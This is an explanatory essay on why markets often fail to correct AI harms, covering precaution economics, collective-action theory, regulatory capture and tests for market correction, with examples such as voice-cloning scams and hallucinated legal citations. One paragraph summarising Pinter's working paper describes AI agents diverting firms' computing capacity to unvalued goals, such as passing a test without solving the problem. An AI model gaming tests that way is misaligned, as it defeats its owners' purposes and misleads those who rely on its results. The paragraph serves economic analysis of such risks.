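# AI harms that markets do not correct: scattered victims and concentrated gains

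## What does it mean for a market to correct a harm?

Artificial intelligence (AI) products sometimes harm the people who pay for them. These customers can complain, ask for a refund or switch to a competitor, and a company that expects this has a commercial reason to fix the product. AI products also harm people who never bought them, and who may not know which company was responsible or even that anyone wronged them. Economists have long expected markets to handle harm to customers better than harm to strangers, and much writing on AI policy assumes they do. This hypothesis can fail in both directions, because customers may be unable to tell that a product is hurting them, and strangers sometimes find a court or regulator willing to make the company pay.

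A *self-correcting harm* is one that costs the firm causing it enough, through lost customers or lower prices, that the firm reduces the harm without new laws. *Counter-pressure* is a broader term for anything that makes a harm costly to those who profit from it, including customers leaving, lawsuits, regulation, insurers and organised opponents.

Suppose a law firm subscribes to an AI research tool, and the tool cites a case that does not exist. (A false statement that an AI system presents as fact is called a *hallucination*.) A lawyer files the citation, the judge looks it up, and the court reprimands the firm and perhaps fines it, as has happened in real cases. The firm knows what went wrong and which product was responsible. It can cancel its contract with the vendor, and its lawyers can tell other lawyers what happened.

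Now suppose a retired man answers the phone and hears his granddaughter crying and asking for bail money. The caller is a fraudster who has copied her voice with a commercial cloning service. The man sends $9,000 and learns that evening that the call was fake. He knows he has lost the money, but not who called him or whose software produced the voice. He has no account with the voice-cloning company to close, because its customer is the fraudster, who got the service he paid for.

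A company can come to bear the cost of a harm it causes in several ways. Most simply, customers can leave or refuse to pay as much. This depends on a rival product being better in the respect that matters; if every legal research tool hallucinates at about the same rate, leaving achieves little. A damaged reputation can also put off people the product has not yet hurt, such as prospective buyers, investors and recruits. Economists have tried to measure this effect by how far a firm's value falls after a scandal, beyond the fines and damages. Customers can also bargain in advance. The law firm can insist on a warranty or a discount, but the grandfather could not have bargained with a company he had never heard of over a call he did not expect.

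Liability can reach further, because a court can make a company pay someone who never dealt with it, provided the victim can find the company, prove the connection and afford the case. Liability also gives insurers a reason to ask about safety, charge careless firms more, or turn them away, since an insurer will have to pay the damages of the firms it covers. But insurance tends to be weakest where liability is already weak. A firm that does not expect to pay damages has little reason to buy cover. The same is true of a firm whose assets are small compared with the harm it might do, because part of its premium would pay for losses that bankruptcy would have spared it anyway.

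### A model of the share that returns

A small model makes the idea more exact. Let x be the amount a firm spends on precaution, C(x) the cost of that precaution, and H(x) the total harm that remains, which falls as x rises. Let s be the share of the harm that returns to the firm by any of the routes above. The firm chooses x to minimise

C(x) + sH(x).

Society as a whole bears all of the harm, so it would set s = 1.

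Suppose precaution costs C = x and the harm is H = 100/(1 + x), both in millions of dollars, and the firm bears a share s of the harm. With no precaution, the harm is $100 million. Spending another million on precaution saves the firm about 100s/(1 + x)² million, so the firm stops spending when that saving falls to one million, which happens when 1 + x = 10√s.

| Share returning to the firm (s) | Precaution (x) | Harm (H) | Total cost to society (x + H) |
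|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 10 | 19 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 20 | 24 |
| 0.04 | 1 | 50 | 51 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Even at s = 1, harm of $10 million remains, because preventing more of it would cost more than the harm prevented. The persistence of a harm is therefore not by itself evidence that the market has failed to correct it. At s = 0.04 the harm is five times as large, yet the firm is minimizing its own costs. It pays $3 million, of which $1 million is for precaution and $2 million is its share of the harm. If it took the precaution that is best for society, it would pay $9.4 million.

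The harm also does not fall in proportion to s. Raising s from 0.04 to 0.25 cuts the harm from 50 to 20, while raising it further to 1 cuts the harm only from 20 to 10. With these functions, fairly modest counter-pressure achieves most of the reduction that full responsibility would. Other functions would give different numbers, so this pattern is possible but not a general law.

Only costs that vary with the firm's own precaution count towards s. A flat levy, or a scandal that the public blames on the whole industry, takes money from a firm without giving it any reason to be more careful. A firm also responds to the harm it believes it causes, which may differ from the actual harm. If it bears the full cost but thinks the harm is a quarter of its real size, it will spend 4 instead of 9, as if s were 0.25.

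Good rivals, warranties, a brand the firm wants to protect, and journalists or researchers who connect an injury with a product all raise s. Expensive switching lowers it. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, named four factors that determine whether lawsuits or safety rules control a risk better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay in full, the chance that the injurer never faces a suit, and administrative costs. The injurer's ability to pay and chance of avoiding a suit directly affect s. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, call an injurer's inability to pay the "judgment proof" problem and its escape from suit the "disappearing defendant" problem. In the grandfather's case, the fraudster is the disappearing defendant. If the grandfather somehow identified the cloning service and it turned out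 to be a start-up with little money, he would face the judgment-proof problem too.

These losses multiply. Suppose victims notice half of the harm, can trace a fifth of what they notice, and recover 40 per cent of what they trace. Then s = 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.04. The figures are invented, and none looks hopeless on its own, but together they produce the third row of the table.

Victims can also defend themselves, which lowers H but may leave s unchanged. In a 2024 law-review article, the legal scholar Noam Kolt recounts how Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, banned answers generated by ChatGPT because they looked reliable but were often wrong. The ban protected the forum's readers but did not require OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to pay anything.

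### Strangers, customers and later selves

An *externality* is a cost that falls on someone outside a transaction. Economists call that person a third party, and call those who trade with the firm, including its customers and investors, second parties. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) gives the example of AEP Ohio, a utility that told residential customers to expect a $27 increase in their electricity bills in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres. Households pay this increase even if they have never used a chatbot.

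Not all of the $27 is a market failure, because when new buyers bid up a price, sellers gain what other buyers lose. A clearer case is when a utility builds grid equipment for data-centre demand that never arrives, since it may then spread the cost over everybody's bills. Ohio's utilities commission requires large data centres to pay for at least 85 per cent of their contracted capacity for up to 12 years, whether or not they use it. In the model's terms, the commission raised s by order. Faivre and Cen note, however, that critics see flaws in the protection.

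Even when the victim is a customer, s is often not high. An employer or school may buy a product that other people use, or every seller may share the same fault. Buyers may also be unable to judge what they have bought. They can inspect some goods before purchase and learn the quality of others by using them, but they cannot judge a *credence good* even after use. The same AI product can fall into different classes for different people. A lawyer can check a chatbot's citation in a minute, but someone who asks it whether a lease is safe to sign may never learn that the answer was poor, and will renew the subscription.

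Other buyers could judge a product but do not. An *internality* is a harm that users cause their later selves because of limited self-control or attention. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) puts externalities and internalities into one economic model, which shows where the market's correction comes from and how it breaks down.

The model has a single AI developer, N identical households and two periods. A household that buys the product gets a benefit u, pays a price p, and suffers some internal harm, for example because the product manipulates it into bad decisions. Every household, buyer or not, also suffers an external harm that grows with the number of users. The developer is a monopolist and charges the most that buyers will pay.

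If households foresee the internal harm, they will pay only u minus that harm. If a product is worth $100 and will later do $30 of damage to its user, the developer can charge only $70. It therefore bears all of the damage through lost revenue, and s is 1, without anyone having to sue or complain. If the damage were $130, there would be no sale. Guerreiro and colleagues then suppose that households ignore the internal harm because of behavioural biases. The developer can now charge $100 in both examples, and it earns no less from the harmful product than it would from a harmless one. For this harm s has dropped from 1 to 0, although every victim is still a paying customer. As a possible case, Guerreiro and colleagues cite experimental work suggesting that people like language-model tools that save effort now, and neglect how prolonged use affects their memory and engagement.

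External harm never enters the price. The developer counts it only if the developer also suffers it, which the model represents by a number χ (chi) that is 1 if the developer does and 0 otherwise. A planner would count the harm to all N households and any harm to the developer. The developer therefore counts χ/(N + χ) of the total harm, which in a country of 100 million households is at most about one part in 100 million.

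Guerreiro and colleagues conclude from this that internalities open a wider gap between private and social incentives than externalities do, because the developer feels a little of the external harm and none of the internal harm. This ranking depends on χ being above 0. If χ is 0, a case they also allow, the developer ignores both kinds of harm equally, and the model shows only that unforeseen harm to users adds to the gap externalities have already opened. The model also has no competitor, so it can't show whether a rival would win customers by warning them.

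Their preferred remedy also assumes that developers are more optimistic about risk than the rest of society. A tax equal to the harm done would set s to 1 and solve the problem if everyone agreed about the risks, but an optimistic developer expects a small tax and releases the product anyway. Taxing expected harm in advance is difficult because the right tax depends on the developer's private beliefs, and a developer can lower its bill by pretending to be more worried than it is. They therefore recommend a required trial on a limited number of users, followed by a decision to approve or withdraw the product. Caps on liability and the difficulty of linking damage to a particular developer strengthen the case for this approach. But their analysis measures welfare by the regulator's beliefs, so the result depends on the quality of the regulator's judgement, and they list regulatory capture (regulation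 that comes to serve the industry) as a significant risk.

Developers sometimes hold back without being ordered to. In the model, a developer that bears some external harm will choose to run a limited trial when the risk looks high enough, and Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as an example. They also see attempts by major insurers to exclude AI liabilities from corporate policies as a sign of the uncertainty. If those exclusions spread, insurance, one of the ordinary ways markets correct harms, will become less available just as firms begin to need it.

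So far s has been a fixed number. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, a working paper dated 25 November, Pinter (2026) lets the strength of correction depend on what everyone else does. Firms in his model give computing capacity to AI agents, which divert some of it to a task the owner does not value, such as passing a test without solving the underlying problem. The agents' objective also includes the firm's profit. As diversion spreads, firms want fewer workers, wages fall, and the remaining useful work becomes more profitable at the margin, which limits further diversion. The chance of a common loss that destroys part of everyone's output works against this correction. Diversion makes the loss more likely, but no firm takes its own contribution into account, and the prospect of loss reduces the reward for useful work more than the reward for diversion.

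With one set of illustrative parameters, the same economy can settle with about 3 per cent of capacity diverted or with about 87 per cent. Pinter also asked leading AI models for plausible parameter values, and their central answers implied a single outcome with little diversion. This exercise makes the assumptions explicit but does not measure anything. The useful lesson is that, in theory, prices may restrain a harm while it is rare but fail to restrain it once it is common.

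### Four properties of victims

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, lists market failures as one of four groups of obstacles to managing AI risk. According to the report, companies have fewer incentives to invest in safety when harms are "diffuse, delayed, or difficult to trace back to their source", and many potential harms fall on third parties. The report adds that firms which spend heavily on reducing risk may fall behind faster rivals.

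The evidence behind this passage is thinner than its confident tone suggests. The works that Bengio and colleagues cite for the sentence on diffuse harms concern environmental policy, tobacco and corporate short-termism. For the next step, about AI companies, one of their sources is an earlier version of the theoretical model by Guerreiro and colleagues. Kolt similarly argues that organisations building AI do not bear the costs of diffuse societal harms, and reports that only about 2 per cent of papers at the leading AI conference relate to safety. That figure is some evidence about researchers' priorities, but weak evidence about how much care a company takes over a particular product. The claim may still be right, and the analogy with pollution is natural, but these sources do not settle whether it holds for any particular AI harm.

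Bengio and colleagues use the example of AI-generated intimate imagery of people who did not consent to it. The victims are third parties, as the argument requires, but each may suffer terribly, and many know exactly what has happened to them. "Diffuse" is a poor description of that injury if it suggests a small loss that nobody feels. *Diffuse victims* are people who bear a harm but are scattered and unorganised, whether each loses a little or a great deal. At least four properties need separating: how much each victim loses, how many victims there are and how scattered they are, whether they notice, and whether they can trace the cause.

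Whether a victim has a financial reason to act depends on the size of that victim's own loss. A harm of $50 million might consist of 500 people losing $100,000 each, or of a million people losing $50 each. Someone who has lost $100,000 will go to the police and may hire a lawyer. For someone who has lost $50, an hour of a lawyer's time costs more than the claim is worth, so individual lawsuits make the firm that caused the harm bear almost none of the loss.

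The effect of the number of victims is more ambiguous. Large, scattered groups seldom organise, because each member does better by leaving the work to others. But if the million victims are customers and notice the harm, each can cancel without organising, and their cancellations may hurt the firm more than 500 lawsuits would. Third parties have nothing to cancel, so they can't put this pressure on the firm.

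The size of a loss doesn't determine whether the victim notices the harm. Someone denied a mortgage by a faulty scoring system may lose a house and still assume the refusal was ordinary. If so, they don't complain, no journalist hears of it, and the lender sees only one fewer borrower among thousands. The Ohio households lose $27, but they can see the loss on their bills.

Last, the victim has to trace the harm, which can involve several levels of responsibility. Bengio and colleagues note that responsibility for an AI system can lie with the model's developer, the company that built an application on it, the organisation that deployed it and the person who used it, and that much of the information needed to connect an injury with a design choice stays inside the companies. The law firm needs to trace its false citation only to the vendor named on its invoice. The grandfather noticed his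 loss within hours, but tracing it is harder. With a subpoena and some luck, he might learn which account paid for the cloned voice, and he would still have to show that the cloning company could reasonably have stopped the fraud.

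## Why do many small losers often lose to a few large winners?

The grandfather who lost $9,000 to a cloned voice could look for other victims and campaign with them for a law requiring cloning services to check whose voice a customer is copying. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) questioned political thinkers' long-held assumption that people with a common interest would do roughly this. He asked whether each member of a group has a reason to take on the work and expense of organising it. He was so pessimistic about large groups that his answer became known as the "zero contribution thesis", according to the political scientist Elinor Ostrom.

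Olson's argument starts from benefits that people receive whether or not they helped to win them. A law on voice cloning, for example, would protect everybody who owns a telephone, including people who gave the campaign nothing. In a large group, one more contribution also makes almost no difference to the result. *The Free Rider Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains such cases in general. If the campaign has too little money, a single contribution won't be enough to save it, and if it has enough, the law will pass anyway. Each person therefore does best to give nothing and benefit from what the others achieve, which economists call free riding. When everybody does this, there is no campaign, and all of them end up worse off than if each had paid a little. This is a *collective-action problem*, and it can arise even when nobody is ignorant or apathetic.

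Small groups can act on a shared interest more easily. If three companies would split a $12 million benefit equally, each would gain $4 million, so any one of them would pay for a $1 million campaign to secure it, even knowing that the other two will contribute nothing. As a group grows, each member's share usually shrinks, and it becomes less likely that any member gains enough to pay for a campaign alone.

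Some large groups do organise, and Olson attributed this to coercion or some "special device". A union can make dues a condition of the job. An association can sell insurance or a trade journal to members only, and lobby with the proceeds. Benefits that go only to contributors are called *selective incentives*. In *Strange Bedfellows Make Normal Politics*, Melnick recounts that American environmental groups have offered calendars, recreation guides and group discounts, though he thinks these explain only part of their success.

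### Two million people against one firm

Suppose a rule lets one firm earn an extra $12 million and costs two million people $15 each. The victims lose $30 million in total, so repeal would leave society $18 million better off. Suppose also that each side's chance of winning equals its share of all the money spent on the dispute. A side that has v at stake and spends a, while its opponent spends b, can expect a net gain of

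v × a/(a + b) − a.

The firm keeps spending until another dollar adds less than a dollar to its expected gain. If the firm has spent $1 million and the victims nothing, one dollar from a victim raises the chance of repeal by about one in a million. That increase is worth $30 to the victims as a group, but the victim who pays the dollar receives only her own share, about 0.0015 cents.

The table shows where spending settles when different numbers of victims manage to act as one and the rest ride free.

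| Victims acting as one | Their joint stake | They spend | The firm spends | Chance of repeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $15 each, separately | Less than a cent | About $15 | Almost zero |
| 20,000 | $300,000 | $7,000 | $286,000 | 2% |
| 800,000 | $12 million | $3 million | $3 million | 50% |
| 2,000,000 | $30 million | $6.1 million | $2.4 million | 71% |

In the first row, the firm needs to spend only about $15 to make even the first dollar a bad investment for any single victim. Real campaigns have minimum costs, and money does not buy laws in such neat proportions, but the same reasoning applies because the firm would still compare its spending with $12 million, while each victim would compare hers with $15.

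The victims don't all have to join. If a campaign that was certain to succeed cost $1.5 million, 200,000 of them could pay $7.50 each and still come out ahead. But those 200,000 would face their own collective-action problem, and the other 1.8 million would benefit without paying.

Low spending on lobbying is poor evidence that little is at stake. In the table, the firm spends most when the sides are evenly matched and almost nothing when it has no organised opponent. *Rent Dissipation and the Social Cost of Price Policy* (Coggins, 1992) found a similar pattern in simulations of a more elaborate economy, where groups used the fewest resources fighting over a favour, relative to its value, when they were very unequal.

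### What industries want and what politicians give them

The Chicago economist George Stigler used this reasoning to explain regulation itself. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he wrote that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. An industry can ask the state for cash, barriers against new rivals, limits on substitute products, or help in fixing prices. Barriers are often worth more than cash, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who want a share of it. Stigler's example was the US quota on imported oil, which cost consumers $5 billion a year in higher prices. The industry would have gained as much from $2.5 billion in cash, but refiners would have had to share that money with every new refinery.

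In Stigler's account, voters tolerate favours to industry that each hurt them slightly, because finding out about a small injury and fighting it is more trouble than the injury itself. A legislator who refuses favours to ten large industries makes ten well-funded enemies. The people those favours would have hurt won't give the legislator enough support to make up for this, since they have little reason to notice any one refusal.

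Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking short-distance freight from the railways. He expected stricter limits where railways faced more competition from trucks, and looser ones where many farmers owned trucks or roads were good. Across 48 states, these three factors explained about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks, and all had effects in the expected direction. Where the average rail journey was 100 miles longer, so that trucks competed less with trains, the limit was about 2,900 pounds higher. For six-wheel trucks, the three factors explained only a quarter of the variation, and the estimated effect of road quality was too imprecise to distinguish from chance.

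This is decent evidence that organised interests mattered, but a regulator who cared only about the public would also allow heavier trucks on better roads. States with long rail journeys probably also differed from the others in size and population density. The limits in Texas and Louisiana are harder to explain as serving the public. Both states allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds on trucks serving one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds on trucks that served two or more and so could compete with the trains.

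A second test, on when states began to license 11 occupations, produced weaker results. Stigler expected states to license an occupation earlier where it was larger and more concentrated in cities. Nine of the 22 estimated effects were statistically significant in the direction he expected, and he conceded that the results "are not robust". A ProMarket essay marking the article's fiftieth anniversary puts overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses.

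Sam Peltzman's 1976 article *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* explains why a politician would set a regulated price below the monopoly price that the industry wants. The politician wants support from both the industry and consumers, and so chooses the price at which a further increase would lose as much support from consumers as it would gain from the industry.

Suppose a product costs $20 to make and buyers take 100 − p units at price p. The industry's profit peaks at $1,600 when the price is $60. Cutting the price to $55 costs the industry only $25 but is worth $212.50 to consumers, so a politician will make the cut unless a dollar for the industry brings more than 8.5 times as much political support as a dollar for consumers. Raising the price from $20 to $25, by contrast, gives the industry $375 and costs consumers $387.50, so the industry needs only a modest advantage in organisation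 to win the increase. Consumers therefore get a price below $60, though typically above the $20 they would pay in a competitive market.

Peltzman has since defended Stigler's broader insight in a less absolute form. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) summarises his point that even rules that do good on balance can protect incumbents. His example is that large drug companies can afford to prove a medicine safe and effective far more easily than small ones can. A strict AI safety rule could likewise protect both the public and the largest developers.

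In the invented dispute above, the firm gains $12 million while its victims lose $30 million, so $18 million is wasted. Economists call this waste a deadweight cost. Becker (1983), in *A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence*, argued that higher deadweight costs discourage the groups that receive favours and encourage those who pay for them to resist. If the rule moved $12 million from the victims to the firm without waste, fully organised victims would have an even chance of repealing it. The waste raises their chance to 71 per cent. It makes practically no difference to the chances of unorganised victims, because a personal stake of $15, like one of $6, is too small to prompt action.

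Ando's *Do interest groups compete?* tested part of this with data on interest-group pressure over additions to the US endangered species list. The groups responded to costs and benefits, but the data did not support the strategic model's assumption that one group adjusts its pressure to its rival's.

American airlines provide another test of interest-group theory. Stigler complained in 1971 that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline since 1938. The Cato Institute's *What Makes Reform Happen* observes that the theory, taken strictly, implies that reform is least likely where policy serves the public worst. Yet Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978 and later abolished the board. Becker's version of the theory fits this better, since a very wasteful policy should be harder to defend, but it can't explain why reform took forty years.

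### Four kinds of politics

The political scientist James Q. Wilson thought that the politics of a proposal depend largely on how it spreads its costs and benefits. He distinguished four cases in *The Politics of Regulation*, a 1980 book he edited. *Models of Regulation*, a review by DeLong (1982), sets them out. The AI proposals in the table are illustrations.

| Wilson's name | Who pays | Who gains | An AI proposal |
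|---|---|---|---|
| Client politics | Many people, a little each | A few | Shield voice-cloning services from lawsuits over scams |
| Entrepreneurial politics | A few | Many people, a little each | Make platforms verify who their advertisers are |
| Interest-group politics | A few | A different few | Move the cost of scam refunds from banks to platforms |
| Majoritarian politics | Many people | Many people | Teach the public, at taxpayers' expense, to recognise cloned voices |

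Wilson's scheme classifies proposals, so the same harm can appear in several rows. Scam advertising falls under entrepreneurial politics when the proposal is to make platforms verify advertisers, but under interest-group politics when banks try to make platforms share the losses. Hallucination in legal research may need no political action if law firms can punish a bad vendor by leaving. If they can't, bar associations already represent them. Rules against astroturfing (paid or automated activity made to look like spontaneous public opinion) would benefit almost everyone slightly, and few of them would know it. Manipulative feeds and flattering chatbots also fall under entrepreneurial politics, but rules against them are harder to pass because many of the people they would protect enjoy the product and may oppose them.

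Scams fit the "little each" in the table, even though $9,000 is a lot for one victim to lose. The grandfather's money is already gone, and a new law would mainly help people who haven't been called yet. If one person in 10,000 loses $9,000 in a year, the average person's expected loss is 90 cents. *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a teaching chapter on interest groups, makes the same point about future victims of gun violence, who are hard to organise because they don't yet know who they are. Past victims can be formidable campaigners, but self-interest no longer explains well why they campaign.

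The same chapter replaces Wilson's "concentrated" and "diffuse" with "organised" and "not organised", arguing that politics helps determine who bears the burden. Its figures show uneven organisation in Washington in 2006, when a directory of lobbying representatives listed 13,776 organised interests. About 52 per cent were companies or trade and professional associations, and 4 per cent were public-interest groups.

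Peter Schuck, whose review DeLong cites, asked what happens when nobody knows who will bear the costs and who will benefit. That uncertainty is a serious problem for applying the scheme to AI. An actor, a programmer and a pensioner may each be unable to tell whether a given AI rule would help them, and if they can't tell, none of them has a clear interest to organise around.

### How scattered groups have won

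Wilson called the second case "entrepreneurial" because someone has to act for people who will not act for themselves. Melnick's example is the consumer advocate Ralph Nader. Nader labelled legislators' votes as for or against the consumer instead of organising consumers, which would have been nearly impossible. Newspapers printed the labels, and election challengers used them. After he had roused the public a few times, the threat of doing it again was often enough. Environmental groups copied the method by publishing a "Dirty Dozen" list of the legislators with the worst records.

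These groups paid their staff with foundation grants, legal fees won in court, and small donations from people who wanted to save a forest and expected nothing for themselves. Free-rider theory does not easily explain the donations, and adding an exception for people who care makes it much weaker than Olson's original. The reformers wrote strict deadlines and a right for citizens to sue into environmental laws, and by Melnick's account they forced companies to spend enormous sums on pollution control. He judges the older theories "seriously incomplete" rather than wrong.

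Officials sometimes protect scattered people even when no one campaigns for it, because they fear a disaster while they are in charge. DeLong reports that an official at the Food and Drug Administration wanted to avoid another disaster like thalidomide, the sedative that caused severe birth defects. This fear best protects people against injuries that a newspaper can photograph. It would do little to protect someone whom a chatbot's flattery slowly leads into bad decisions.

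Trumbull's 2012 book *Strength in Numbers* is the most direct challenge to Olson. Using case studies from retail, credit, pharmaceuticals and farming in several countries, Trumbull argues that diffuse interests win quite often. He thinks their main difficulty is legitimacy, because they have to persuade legislators that their aims deserve more weight than industry's. They do this through alliances of activists, regulators and some companies, united by a shared account of the public interest. His examples include European farm policy and American drug policy, where he finds industry weaker than people commonly think. Jonathan Rauch's review, excerpted in the P2P Foundation's *Book of the Day*, adds that being scattered can itself help, because the public trusts a group that doesn't look self-interested. Policy can also create a constituency, as when Franklin Roosevelt's government introduced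 federal pensions before retired people thought of themselves as a group.

Case studies like these show that scattered groups can win. They can't show how often, because nobody has a list of all the harms that never reached a legislature. Many of the victories also depended on a concentrated ally. Melnick borrows Bruce Yandle's phrase "Baptists and bootleggers" for such coalitions. Baptists want the bars closed on Sunday for moral reasons, and bootleggers want the same law because it removes their competition. American makers of ozone-destroying chemicals came to support the treaty restricting those chemicals once they saw they could profit from it. Melnick stresses that the bootleggers are usually the junior partners and can't sustain a policy for long without the Baptists. *Power to the Partners*, in Stanford Social Innovation Review, draws on records of the behaviour of more than 20,000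 organisations and 1,700 coalitions, and concludes that only certain kinds of coalition succeed systematically.

### What it takes to prove capture

When scattered victims lose, critics often say that the industry has captured its regulator. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, argue that people make this claim far more often than the evidence supports. A common example is an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the new federal railway commission, because it would come to take "the business and railroad view of things". As Carpenter and Moss point out, the letter is a prediction by one man with a stake in the matter, so it doesn't show what the commission went on to do.

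One test for regulatory capture requires the accuser to show three things. First, they must say what policy would serve the public, specifically enough that others could prove them wrong. Second, they must show that the actual policy moved away from that standard and towards the industry's interest. Third, they must show that the industry intended this shift and that its actions plausibly caused a good part of it. Showing that the industry profited is not enough, because every regulation benefits somebody. If AI companies lobby, spend money on elections and then get a weak law, the cause may be capture, or the legislature may have disliked the stronger law for its own reasons.

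Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture from strong capture. Suppose a rule would bring $100 million in benefits and cost $40 million, and industry influence reduces the benefits by $25 million. The public is still $35 million better off than with no rule, so capture is weak and repeal would be a mistake. If influence reduced the benefits by $70 million, the rule would do net harm. Capture would then be strong, and the public would do better to abolish the rule or start again.

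Several famous cases look weaker as examples of regulatory capture under this standard. In 1927 American radio regulators refused to widen the broadcast band, and scholars later blamed established stations that wanted to keep out competitors. Moss and Carpenter report in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* that a re-examination found essentially no evidence of this, and that listeners and manufacturers had also supported the decision. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, commentators called the Minerals Management Service a captured agency, but some of the pressure to favour the oil industry had come from voters and elected legislators. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare, and that companies now more often try to weaken regulation than to use it against competitors.

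Carpenter and Moss's standard may be too strict. The New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls it exceptionally demanding and notes that they admit perhaps no case meets it without controversy. The old airline board comes closest. Companies rarely write down an intention to defeat the public interest, and many sincerely believe that their interests match the public's. At a panel discussion that The Regulatory Review covered, the law professor Sidney Shapiro argued that when an agency frequently adopts rules favouring the companies it regulates, this "raises at least an inference of capture". Such an inference is a good reason to investigate the agency but not to abolish it.

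### When scattered victims should lose

The theory most strongly predicts that the public will lose when each person's expected loss is small or unknown, the gainers are few and agree with one another, and no organised group loses alongside the public. Undetected astroturfing comes close to meeting these conditions, because readers who don't know that someone bought a flood of comments have no grievance to organise around. The fine print of AI laws may be similar, even where voters care about a law's main aim, because few people outside the industry will read the definition of a reporting threshold.

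Victims should do better when somebody else has enough at stake to pay for the fight. A bank that must refund defrauded customers has a reason to use its existing lawyers and lobbyists against whoever let the scam through. Lawyers can have a similar reason to act for victims if they stand to earn money from a successful lawsuit. Victims should also do better when they already belong to an association formed for another purpose, as many retired people and most lawyers do. It should also help if the harm is vivid and easy to blame on a named company, because a politician can then win votes by attacking the company.

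The theory would be in doubt if legislatures regularly imposed costs on a united industry to help victims who were unaware, unorganised and without allies, or if victims with rich allies and a public scandal kept losing. A single result either way proves little. In the invented dispute, even two million people acting in perfect unison, with more than twice as much at stake as the firm, lose 29 times in 100.

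## What evidence would show that a market is correcting a harm?

In the model of a firm weighing precaution against harm, the outcome depends almost entirely on s, the share of the harm that returns to the firm. No company reports s, and outsiders can't calculate it from what companies do report. But there are six signs, observable at least in principle, that each give outsiders a way to test whether s is high or low.

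| Test | Question | Expected answer if the market is correcting the harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Customer share | What share of the loss falls on paying customers? | Most of it |
| 2. Notice and trace | Can the people who lose notice the harm and trace it to a product? | Yes, soon enough to act |
| 3. Customer response | Do customers leave, or pay more for safer versions? | Yes, one or the other |
| 4. Voluntary fix | Do firms pay for a fix and advertise it without legal compulsion? | Yes |
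| 5. Legal price | Does the harm fall sharply only when its legal price rises? | No, it falls without that |
| 6. Harm per use | Does the harm fall per use without moving elsewhere? | Yes |

The *legal price* of a harm is what a firm expects to pay for it in fines, damages and compulsory refunds.

### Applying the tests

Test 1 mostly involves calculating the share of the losses that falls on customers. If false citations from a research tool cost law firms $8 million in fines and wasted work, and cost courts and opposing parties another $2 million, the customer share is 80 per cent. For cloned-voice scams like the one on the grandfather, the share is close to zero. The calculation is harder for free products such as free feeds, where the paying customers are advertisers rather than users. But a platform loses advertising income when its users leave, so it makes sense to count free users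 as customers if their departure would cost the firm money.

A high customer share does little to correct a harm that customers can't see. To apply test 2, researchers could give users a mix of sound and faulty answers and count how many faults they catch, or ask known victims when they learned of the harm and whom they blamed.

A company may not answer for a harm even when the harm can be traced to it and so passes test 2. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined 962 cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports about AI failures. Many incidents in which a large technology company had both built and run the system drew little or no formal response. Deepfakes whose makers nobody could identify seemed to provoke the strongest demands for new laws. When someone did respond, organisations tended to get a stronger response than individuals,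 such as a formal investigation instead of a blog post. Richards and colleagues call this last finding tentative, and only 48 of the 962 incidents had a recorded response.

Test 3 is what customers do once they know about the harm. Suppose a safer version of a product spares each user $8 of expected loss a month and costs the maker $4 more per user to run. If users will pay $5 extra for it, the maker has a reason to offer it, even though users underestimate the benefit. If they will pay only $3 extra, the maker can't cover the added cost and will probably drop the safer version. Cancellations are harder to interpret than prices, because customers also leave when a rival is cheaper or faster. A good study would compare a firm's cancellations after an incident with those at similar firms that had none.

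Test 4 asks for advertising as well as spending because a firm that advertises a fix evidently expects buyers to care about it. Advertising alone isn't enough because it costs little, and a fix made under legal pressure doesn't count. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) describes several companies that changed their products after AI incidents. Meta shut down face recognition on Facebook in November 2021, eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement. Cruise, a robotaxi company, recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles after an accident in October 2023. The paper attributes such changes to pressure from regulators, courts or the press, so they are poor examples of voluntary fixes.

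Test 5 is the most useful for showing that a market has *not* been correcting a harm. Suppose a harm falls by 5 per cent a year everywhere until one country introduces a large penalty, as Taiwan did for scam advertising. If the harm then drops by 60 per cent in that country and keeps falling by 5 per cent a year elsewhere, the firms could have reduced it earlier but didn't find it worth the money. Because the test includes the word "only", a harm that was already falling by 30 per cent a year passes, even if a new law later speeds up the fall. Researchers also need to check the months before a law takes effect, because the threat of a penalty is part of the legal price and a firm may act early to weaken the case for the law.

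Total harm can be a misleading measure in test 6. If use of a product grows tenfold while injuries triple, harm per use has fallen by 70 per cent, so the product is safer even though more people are getting hurt. Harm can also move from one company's product to another's. Suppose a voice-cloning service checks its customers' identities and the scam calls made with its voices fall from 10,000 to 1,000 a month. If scam calls made with a less careful rival's voices rise from 2,000 to 10,500, the first company can advertise a 90 per cent reduction, but total calls have fallen by only about 4 per cent.

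### How an event study isolates a reputational penalty

Firms seldom publish the records that tests 3 and 4 require. Share prices are public, and economists have used them to estimate the *reputational penalty*, which is what a scandal costs a firm beyond fines and damages. A share price depends on the profits investors expect, so if investors think customers will leave, the price should fall as soon as the news arrives, before anyone has cancelled.

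The method is called an *event study*. The researcher first estimates how a firm's shares normally move with the market, using about a year of daily prices from before the news. The *abnormal return* on a given day is the part of the movement that this relationship does not predict:

abnormal return = R − (α + βM).

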